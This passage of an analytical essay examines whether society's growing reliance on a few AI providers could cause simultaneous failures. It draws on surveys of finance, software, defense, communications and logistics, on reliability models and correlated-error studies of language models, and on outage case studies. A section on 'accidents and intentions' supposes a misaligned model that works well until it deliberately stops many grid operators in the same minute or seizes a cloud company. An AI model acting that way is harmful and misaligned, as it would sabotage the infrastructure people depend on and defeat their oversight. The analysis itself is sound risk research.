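The evidence for premise 2 comes mostly from the same British survey. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), allows a rough comparison:

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or use cases that outside companies supply | 33% | 39% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |
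| Three largest model providers' share | 44% | 54% |

All four numbers rose, but the direction is more trustworthy than the size of the change because the mix of firms and the questions changed between the editions. The last row also compares model providers in general with providers of model APIs, which let a firm's software call a model on somebody else's computers.

Outside suppliers also account for 53 percent of the high-materiality AI systems in the 2026 survey, the ones that matter most, compared with 39 percent of all AI systems. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the 53 percent figure together with a reply from techUK, a trade body, that sovereignty depends on control and choice. A bank can have both with an outside supplier if it has a good contract and can leave.

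It is doubtful that a bank could leave its cloud supplier. Many firms described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, and only a minority had tested their exit plans, though an untested plan may still work. Banks also use cloud suppliers for much more than AI, so part of this dependence would exist without language models.

The 79 percent figure is a share of supplier relationships, not of firms. Suppose ten banks each use two cloud suppliers, and 16 of the 20 relationships (80 percent) are with the three largest suppliers. All ten banks use at least one of those three if the other four relationships belong to four different banks, but only eight do if two banks hold all four. The percentage tends to understate how many banks a big supplier reaches. It may overstate how helpless those banks would be without that supplier, since a bank with two suppliers might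 be able to move its work from one to the other.

The 54 percent is also divided among three model providers. If their shares were equal, each would have 18 percent of the relationships, and if one failed, most of the other relationships would keep working. That is some way from the single common point that paralysis needs, because a flaw or an attacker would have to affect all three providers.

But the cloud and model layers overlap. Large model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are also the largest Western cloud companies. A bank that buys storage from one company and a language model from another may depend on the same data centers for both, even though its vendor list would show two separate companies. Nobody outside the suppliers seems to have a full map of these overlaps.

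In August 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's warned of "systemic dependency", in which an outage at one AI or cloud provider reaches many financial firms at once, according to Eastern Eye. Banks have traditionally had different suppliers for different systems, but with generative AI, many could end up on the same models and computers. Moody's also warned of "vendor dependence", in which a few dominant suppliers gain power over the prices that banks pay. It added that banks could limit their dependence, since they know how to negotiate technology contracts, keep control of their own data, and could use open models or several providers.

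Research that the ECB published on 18 November 2026, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, adds that banks can share a risk even when they use AI for different purposes. If one bank scores loans, another looks for fraud and a fund manages its portfolio using the same model or cloud service, a fault in it would affect all three. According to EconoTimes, the paper also notes that banks lend to and invest in companies that rely on AI, so a bank with no AI of its own could still lose money if its borrowers' systems failed. The paper recommends better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

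The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for some thirty governments, had already argued in January 2025 that a flaw in a widely used general-purpose model could cause simultaneous failures in sectors as different as finance and health care. Moody's and the ECB have brought the warning closer to the people who decide what a bank may buy. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said in November 2026 that a year earlier the ECB had associated AI mainly with inflated share prices. As Bentzien reported in *Vujcic* (2026), he now also counted fast adoption, cyberattacks and banks' reliance on a small group of technology suppliers among the risks.

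There is a reasonable case for relying on a few large providers. The ECB has noted that they often have privileged access to the models that are best at finding security flaws, along with staff who know how to use them, so a small bank that ran its own systems might be easier to break into. But about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside suppliers. Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of the major incidents, and most malicious incidents did little damage. Large suppliers may therefore make small failures rarer while making a large one possible, and the risk of a large one would not show up in figures from ordinary years.

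The concentration is worse for Europe because American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most capable models. Lagarde wants Europe to make itself indispensable to the AI supply chain so that nobody abroad can cut off tools it needs. She was thinking of the recent suspension of two American models in June 2026.

### Software

AI-written code reaches organizations that have never bought an AI product. A port or a phone company that avoids AI still installs software updates from suppliers whose programmers use it.

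Programmers were among the first to adopt AI. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, though more distrusted the accuracy of the results than trusted it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, estimated in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. Both figures are probably higher now, because coding tools have improved a great deal since then. They are also hard to interpret, because "AI writing code" can mean anything from a tool completing the end of a line to an agent writing a whole program.

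Programmers seem to be moving from asking AI for advice toward letting it act under supervision. The ECB paper cites an Anthropic index of Claude chatbot use, in which people handed over a whole task, instead of working on it with the AI, in 39 percent of task-oriented conversations in August 2025, up from 27 percent in January. The index covers all kinds of work, not just programming, and only one company's customers. A person who hands over a task in a conversation is also delegating much less than a company that hands over a function.

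Dependence on AI works differently in software than in banking. If every coding model stopped tomorrow, the programs that AI had already written would keep running. At first, programmers would change and repair them more slowly, as most did a few years ago. Later, they might have to maintain large programs that no person had ever read closely.

This bears on condition 3, that the damage spreads faster than people can repair it. Suppose a software fault stops a port's cranes, and the port's supplier needs an AI to find the fault. If the attacker has disabled that AI, the port has lost its means of repair as well as its cranes. No published figure shows how many companies are in this position, and a company might not know it is until an attack happens.

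### Defense

Defense ministries announce AI contracts more readily than they reveal how soldiers use the products. The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map and flags objects that may be targets. Officers then decide what to attack. NATO bought a version in 2025.

Generative AI has entered defense mainly through large purchases from a few developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site where military and civilian staff could use a chatbot, at first Google's Gemini. The chatbot has an advisory role, mostly in office work such as research and drafting documents.

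Classified networks hold the plans and intelligence that matter most to the argument, and they had fewer AI suppliers. Anthropic's Claude was the first model of its class to be widely used on them, through Palantir and Amazon, before the Pentagon ordered its removal in 2026. OpenAI and others have since agreed to supply models for classified work, and this competition counts somewhat against premise 2. But it is unclear from the announcements how many of those models an officer on a particular network can use, or how much planning is done with each.

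Weapons reached supervised action long ago, without modern AI. The Phalanx gun, in service with the US Navy since 1980, can find, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. This is about as clear a case of critical dependence on a machine as any in the sector, because no sailor can aim a gun at a missile that is seconds from the ship. The guns have no common point in the usual sense, since each has its own radar and computer and keeps working if another breaks, but they do share a design, like the ten hospitals' generators.

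Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every shot, so it leaves room for much more delegation. Only an army itself could find out how well it can plan a campaign without its AI tools, by running an exercise with them turned off, and it would have good reason to keep the result secret.

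### Communications

Phone networks have adjusted themselves for well over a decade. Under the 4G standards, a base station can discover its neighbors and update the settings for handing a moving caller from one station to the next without an engineer's help. Most of these functions follow fixed rules. Operators have added machine learning, for example to predict faults or to save electricity by switching off radio equipment at quiet hours.

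TM Forum, an industry association, grades this automation from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where the network runs itself in all conditions. Some operators, including China Mobile, aim for level 4. Operators have largely graded themselves, often for one part of the network at a time. A high grade also doesn't show whether engineers could take over. No telecoms regulator seems to publish anything comparable to the Bank of England's survey.

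Society is closer to depending critically on AI for spam filtering than for anything in the phone network. Google claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and no workforce could sort that much mail by hand. Without the filters, email would become miserable to use and dangerous for careless users within a day or so. But people would still have telephones and messaging apps, and each large mail company trains its own filters.

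Countries are more likely to end up depending on the same AI through their network equipment suppliers. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia sell most of the world's radio equipment for mobile networks. If operators let AI control their radios, many will probably buy that AI from the company that made the radios. The networks of dozens of countries could then share one design without any government having chosen it.

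### Logistics

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' routes and was supposed to cut their travel time by 10 percent. In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots carry whole shelves to the workers, and the shelves stand so close together that people cannot easily walk in and pick items themselves. Those warehouses depend critically on the robots and the software that steers them. They depend much less on DeepFleet, because older software steered the robots before it, and going back would apparently increase travel time by about 10 percent.

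Many claims about AI in logistics also count conventional automation as AI. Container ports have automatic cranes, gates and vehicles, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that all ten of the country's largest container ports used some automation. Much of that is conventional control software. A terminal may be impossible to run without it, but no AI developer supplies it or could switch it off.

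Freight brokers are closer to the kind of delegation that premise 1 describes. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, has AI agents that read customers' emails, quote prices and book loads. By its own count, they completed millions of tasks in 2025. People did this work by email and telephone until very recently, so for now the fallback is staff who remember how to do it. Driverless trucks, which began commercial runs in Texas in 2025, carry a negligible share of freight.

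Dockworkers are the best example of the resistance Jedlička expects. Their union on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract in 2025 that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals until 2030. The union wanted to protect jobs, not prevent strategic paralysis, but the contract also keeps people who can run a port on the payroll. Most warehouses and freight brokers have no such contract.

### The sectors compared

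The entries below for critical dependence are judgments, because nobody has measured it in any of these sectors.

| Sector | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | Work cannot be done without AI | Provider concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI | Rare for trades and payments; 5% of surveyed asset managers give AI some authority | Fraud checks come closest, and fixed rules could partly replace them | High: in the UK, the top three hold 79% of cloud and 54% of model API relationships |
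| Software | Most programmers | Common and growing | Existing programs keep running; repairs may come to depend on AI | Probably high, since a few developers make the leading models; no neutral figure |
| Defense | Common in office work and intelligence | Some missile defenses, mostly with older software | Missile defense needs automation; for planning, unknown | A few suppliers on classified networks; shares of use not public |
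| Communications | Fault prediction | Routine network settings, mostly by fixed rules | Spam filtering | Three companies sell most mobile radio equipment; no figure for AI |
| Logistics | Route planning and price quotes | Warehouse robots, freight booking | Some warehouses need robots, but could use older control software | No reliable figure |

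## When do separate users of AI fail together?

A supplier's market share does not show how often its customers would fail at the same time. Ten banks that rent computers from one cloud company could still break down on different days, because each set up its software with its own mistakes. A shared flaw could also stop ten ports on the same morning, even if they bought their AI from ten different companies. Premise 2, that delegation converges on a few AI systems, matters for paralysis only if the users then fail together.

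### What a small shared cause does

Suppose ten companies each run a power grid, and each grid has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected wait for such a day is about 20 million times the age of the universe.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other dangerous installations do not trust numbers like that, and one of their corrections is the beta-factor model. It splits each operator's failures into those with a cause of their own and a fraction β (beta) whose cause stops every operator at once. If *p* is the chance that one operator fails and there are *n* operators, then approximately:

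P(all fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

If β is 10 percent, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and the second term is still tiny. All ten grids then fail together about once every three years, although each one is as reliable as before.

| Operators | Independent failures | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
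| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, is 10 percent, a third operator adds almost no protection and the next seven add none. From the third operator on, only lowering β helps much. A government that counted ten grid companies as ten independent safeguards would greatly overestimate its protection.

The model is crude, because a real shared cause might stop only four operators out of ten, and β has to be estimated from joint failures, which are rare by definition. But assuming independence is hard to defend too. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that no experiment can justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail. The figure of 10⁻²⁰ comes entirely from the assumption, and no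 test could check it.

### Programs that different people wrote

Copies of a program contain the same bugs, so running a second copy does not protect against them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recounts how computer scientists proposed N-version programming in 1978 to get around this. Several teams write their own program from the same specification, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If one of three programs goes wrong, the other two outvote it. This works well only if the programs go wrong on different inputs.

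*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program without working together. Each version then went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) stressed that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but their few failures overlapped.

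Programs can fail together without sharing any code, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on its own random half of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but here they both fail on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as often.

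In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work. Their finding concerns one programming problem, and it does not make a second version useless. In the example above, the second program still halves the failure rate, though independent failures would reduce it far more.

The question has come back because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment again with many versions of the same program. Ten versions from one model may fail together more often than Knight and Leveson's did, since different people wrote theirs.

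### How everyone can lose by choosing the better system

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that users who share a system can be worse off even if nothing ever breaks. So monoculture is not always a trade in which users accept a small risk of failing together in return for a better system's small daily gains.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Neither firm knows the candidates' true value. Each can rank them with its own staff or with an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. The argument has four steps:

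1. Suppose at first that the algorithm is only as accurate as the staff, and that the rival uses it. A firm then does better with its own staff. If it hires second, the algorithm offers it the runner-up on a list whose top name has gone, while its staff may offer a fresh first choice, who is better on average.
2. If the algorithm were perfect, the firm would do better with the algorithm. So at some accuracy in between, the two options are equally good.
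3. At that accuracy, the firm would be better off if its rival went back to using staff, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.
4. Two firms that both use staff therefore do better than two that both use the algorithm. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm gains by buying it whatever the other does. Both buy it, and both end up worse off.

Steps 1 and 3 are assumptions about how rankings go wrong and may not hold for every kind of error. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everybody down because each driver sensibly takes it.

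*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalizes the model and proves that when firms choose for themselves, they lose at most half of the best possible total value. The paradox also requires an algorithm that is only somewhat better than people. If the algorithm is far better, both firms gain from sharing it.

The incentive is the useful part for premise 2. A monoculture can form without anyone planning or misunderstanding it, because each user may have good reason to do what the others do. A bank that fully understood common-mode failure might still buy the model its competitors use.

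### A defense of monoculture

Raghavan later wrote a partial defense of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), they consider three objections, mostly about hiring.

The best-known objection is exclusion. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it ranks low may never find work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs does not depend on the algorithm. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without under any system. An applicant who comes second at one firm is likely to rank first at the next, because the winner has left the pool.

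Another objection concerns agency. A single algorithm might leave people unable to improve their chances through effort, or give them one big target to game. Hedden and Raghavan think agency can count for or against a single algorithm, since an algorithm can reward new qualifications, and a market with many algorithms favors people who have the time and money to send many applications.

They take more seriously the objection about information, which is that ten separate evaluators know more between them than one does. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates whose value they could estimate only roughly. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. Separate evaluators also explore more. If one shared system undervalues somebody early, it may never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

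Hedden and Raghavan reply that a monoculture can pool the separate estimates. In the simulations, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates did best. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be impractical, since somebody still has to produce those estimates.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to power grids and payment systems. Hedden and Raghavan discuss lending briefly, leave criminal justice and medicine to future work, and do not discuss infrastructure.

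Hedden and Raghavan's answer on exclusion does not apply to outages, because it depends on a fixed supply of jobs, where one applicant's rejection is another's offer. When a shared fault stops the cranes at one port, no other port gains a working crane, and all ten ports can stop. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar case, film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect competition to limit the sameness, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were the same. Infrastructure companies have a weaker reason to be different. A phone company that ran an unusual system would pay for it every day and benefit only on the rare day when its rivals went down.

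Pooling also helps separate users of AI, but it can create a new way for them to fail together. If ten grid operators averaged their forecasts of demand, they would make fewer mistakes, but they would all depend on the computer that did the averaging. That computer would be a single point of failure unless each operator could go back to its own forecast.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when only one algorithm is responsible. This advantage of monoculture is probably greater in infrastructure, where engineers can repair a flaw in a shared system once for everybody. That makes condition 3, which requires damage to spread faster than people can repair it, less likely to hold.

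### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Applying the beta-factor formula to AI requires a value for β, and nobody seems to have measured one for AI in grids, ports or armies. Researchers have measured something related, how much the mistakes of different language models overlap on tests.

In the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford University's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, the models matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face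 questions, most of which had ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for random choice.

Models made matching mistakes more often when they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture, or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a company raised the rate of matching mistakes by about 2 percentage points, while making either model one standard deviation more accurate raised it by about 5 points. The most accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

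A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A hospital that bought one as its main system and the other as its backup would have had almost no protection against these shared errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to score résumés. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰ of applicants, or 0.3 percent, would have got no interview. In the simulation, about 20 percent got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because some people suit no job on offer, but it shows that applying to 20 firms can improve a person's chance of an interview much less than 20 independent decisions would.

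Two AI systems can be wrong at the same time without giving the same wrong answer. If both send a port's trucks to the wrong place, it hardly matters whether they choose the same wrong place. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect no such questions, even if each model had missed 70 percent of the test. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the 160, which would make correct models look as though they shared an error.

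A newer result is less discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models failed together on only 1.6 percent of the questions. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Ten users with ten different models would seldom all be wrong, but most of them would often be wrong together, and they would not know which model to believe.

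*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

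The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Every error includes the outcome, which pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two people who knew nothing and always answered "about 50 percent" would have errors with a correlation close to 1, even if the small variations in their answers were unrelated. The comparison with humans helps only if researchers measured human errors in the same way.

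Spiro also tested whether people had begun to copy the models' mistakes, which would make people a weaker fallback. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Spiro found no detectable shift in human forecasts toward the models' forecasts after accounting for new information. But the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and ordinary office workers might copy a chatbot more readily.

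### AI traders in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (September 2026) studied models' actions rather than their answers to test questions. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations that differed in price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each of the 21 pairs of models, they compared the part of the trades that did not respond to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The more capable the two models were, the more closely this part matched. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference.

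Kim and colleagues found a company effect, but the two results are compatible. The effect was small on HELM, and the other study's 21 pairs, drawn from seven models, are too few to detect a small effect. Both studies found that more capable models have more correlated errors. If every bank wants one of the best models, the banks' errors may be less independent than their range of suppliers suggests.

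Ross and colleagues express the problem in a formula much like the beta-factor model's. Let σ² be the variance of one model's leftover trades, ρ the average correlation between models, and *N* the number of traders. The variance of the average trade is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because their separate errors cancel out. The second does not change, so it corresponds to β*p*. In the data, this floor was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, so adding traders could remove only about half of the variance, however many joined.

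Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market for a single asset. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random traders, because the models agreed on something true. Next, they gave every AI trader the same false commentary in each round, claiming that the figure for the asset's true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

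The experiment is less general than that number may suggest. The commentary told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect comes from the models following instructions. Each simulated market also contained only one family of models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mix of families would have resisted better. But it identifies another cause of shared failure that a list of suppliers would miss, since different systems can read the same false news.

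Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which things fail together, from propagation, in which one failure causes others. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) has a similar distinction in its market model. Traders whose AI signals are correlated make prices more volatile, but they amplify a crisis only if there is also feedback, meaning that AI predictions change the conditions being predicted. If a fraction *r* of each shock comes back this way, losses are multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*). Meng and Chen put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger. The range is rough because they had to infer which investors used AI from patterns in regulatory filings.

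### The layers that users can share

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, separate the risk from one model that everybody uses from the risk of several models that fail in step because they have similar data or architecture. The sharing can also happen further down, in the companies and machines that run the models:

| Shared layer | Who shares it | How users could fail together | What would separate them |
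|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model behaves) | Users of one model, including firms that adapt it for themselves | The same input causes the same error everywhere | A different model |
| Training data | Rival developers who train on much of the same internet text | Different models miss the same unusual cases | Different data, which is hard to find |
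| Provider | Customers of one company, even if they use different models | The company has a fault, changes its service or withdraws it | A second company |
| Cloud | Developers who rent the same data centers | Every model that runs there stops | Another cloud, or one's own computers |
| Chips | Nearly everyone, since a few companies design most AI chips | A design flaw affects all, or nobody can get replacements | Another design, and software that runs on it |

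Users whose AIs share weights or training data mostly fail together by getting wrong answers, while users who lose a shared provider, cloud or supply of chips get no answers. Staff notice within minutes when an AI stops working. They may take months to notice wrong answers that look normal, and a backup with the same blind spot would give the same wrong answers.

Each layer contributes to β, so separating users at one layer removes only that layer's contribution. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that shared weights cause 5 percent of a grid operator's failures, a shared cloud 3 percent and shared chips half a percent. If the ten operators each switched to a different model but kept the same cloud and chips, β would fall from 8.5 to 3.5 percent. Two hospitals that use models from different developers can still fail together if their shared data center loses power.

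Training data is the layer customers can do least about. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when several models trained on one dataset will all fail on the same case. Some failures come from the randomness of training, and training a new model helps with those. Others occur because the data lacks the relevant cases, and retraining on the same data does not help. If a kind of case makes up a fraction *p* of the population, a random sample of *m* cases contains none of that kind with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ. For a case that occurs once in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes a sample of about 46,000.

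Cohen and colleagues proved their results for simple yes-or-no classifiers, which are very different from modern language models, but the worry applies especially to emergencies. If ten grid companies each train a system on records that contain no severe solar storm, all ten systems may mishandle the first such storm on the same day.

The benchmark studies cover only the weights, data and provider layers. For the cloud and chips, past outages are a better guide to shared failures than any test of a model's answers.

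### Accidents and intentions

All this work treats failure as a chance event. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for organizations that deploy groups of AI agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "monoculture collapse" among six ways such groups fail. They say they mainly cover unreliable AI, not AI that deceives people. The beta-factor model, the hiring models and the benchmarks have the same limitation.

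A misaligned AI would choose when to fail. Suppose ten grid operators all run instances of the same misaligned model, which does excellent work until it has a reason to stop. Their records would show hardly any failures, and an engineer who estimated *p* and β from those records would conclude that the grids were very safe. But the chance that all ten go down together would be roughly the chance that the AI is misaligned and decides to act, regardless of how many operators there are or how reliable each one is.

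Accidents with separate causes usually leave time to repair one system before the next breaks, but an AI that chose when to act could stop all ten in the same minute, which is what Warden wanted from parallel attack.

Studies of correlated errors may not measure this danger, even indirectly. Two models that miss the same questions about Colombian law may have different aims, and two that rarely make the same mistake might still cooperate. Instances of a single model are the clearest concern because they presumably share whatever aims their training produced, though they may not be able to coordinate. Lower layers, such as cloud computing, matter in a different way, because an AI that gained control of a large cloud company could cut off customers who had never used that AI.

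Buying AI from several developers may protect people better against deliberate failure than against ordinary error. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies tend to act alike, but nobody knows whether their misaligned aims would also be similar.

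## What happened when a shared system failed or was withdrawn?

No AI is known to have shut down a system that a whole sector relied on, so the closest evidence comes from accidents and government orders. Four cases from 2024 to 2026, two involving ordinary software and two involving AI, can serve as natural experiments, in which one thing changed without a researcher arranging it.

The cases bear mostly on premise 3, that fallbacks decay until a dependence becomes critical. A dependence is critical when the time people need to get the function back by any means, including doing the work by hand (*R*), is longer than the time until its loss does serious harm (*H*). A supermarket chain with three days of food in its stores can survive a two-day failure of its ordering system but not a two-week one. Companies and newspapers usually report something about *R*, but hardly anyone estimates *H*.

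### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Falcon, made by the security company CrowdStrike, monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. It runs in the innermost part of Windows, where one error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small update that made Falcon try to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty. Windows crashed, and usually crashed again after restarting.

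CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them one by one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. But they belonged largely to big organizations, so airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters in many countries lost the use of computers on the same morning. CrowdStrike's chief executive said 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July.

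*R* varied a good deal among customers with the same fault. Most American airlines were close to normal within a few days. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Even after its computers restarted, the software that assigns crews to planes could not catch up with the backlog. At some Indian airports, staff wrote boarding passes by hand.

Recovering from the Falcon outage was probably easier than recovering from the loss of an AI would be. Engineers knew the fix within hours, and it involved deleting a file, which takes no rare skill. Macs kept working, as did Windows computers without Falcon, so technicians could look up the instructions.

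### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the largest cloud company, and its oldest group of data centers is in northern Virginia. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the address of a database service there disappeared from the internet's directory, which translates names into numeric addresses. Amazon later explained that two copies of an automated program had been updating the directory at the same time. The slower copy replaced a new entry with an old one, which the faster copy then deleted in a routine clean-up, leaving the service's entry blank.

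Engineers corrected the directory by hand in under three hours, but the outage lasted about fifteen hours. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost contact with the database, fallen behind, and then become too overloaded to catch up. Amazon acknowledged that it had no established procedure for recovering from this. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite, Signal, the payment app Venmo, and Lloyds Bank in Britain, 6,000 kilometers from the fault.

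Most of the delay thus came from propagation. AWS recovered because its staff understood the automation well enough to switch it off and do its work themselves. A company that had lost such staff would have had a much longer *R*.

The outage is poor evidence about substitution because most customers waited for Amazon to fix it. A customer could keep a second copy of its systems in another region or with another company, but this costs money every month. The copy would also have been of limited use to customers whose systems elsewhere still relied on Virginia for some functions.

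### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic under export controls to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. The government was worried about a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

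The models came back in stages:

- On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They numbered around 100 and included both government agencies and private companies, according to Berker (2026), in *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*.
- On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the government lifted the controls, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.
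- On the afternoon of 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back "soon after," according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which gives no date.

Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models, but not every earlier user of Mythos 5 had regained it. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported only about 100 approved American organizations that week, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

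European users depended on a decision they had no part in. The directive cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and EU officials raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

#### What users lost

Evidence of losses is thin. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies wrote to the government two days after the suspension, complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and created uncertainty in the market. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the order would cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers did. Although critics of the ban had good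 reason to emphasize the damage, nobody in the article named a service that had stopped or put a figure on the losses.

Some analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the US government's electronic spying, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions.

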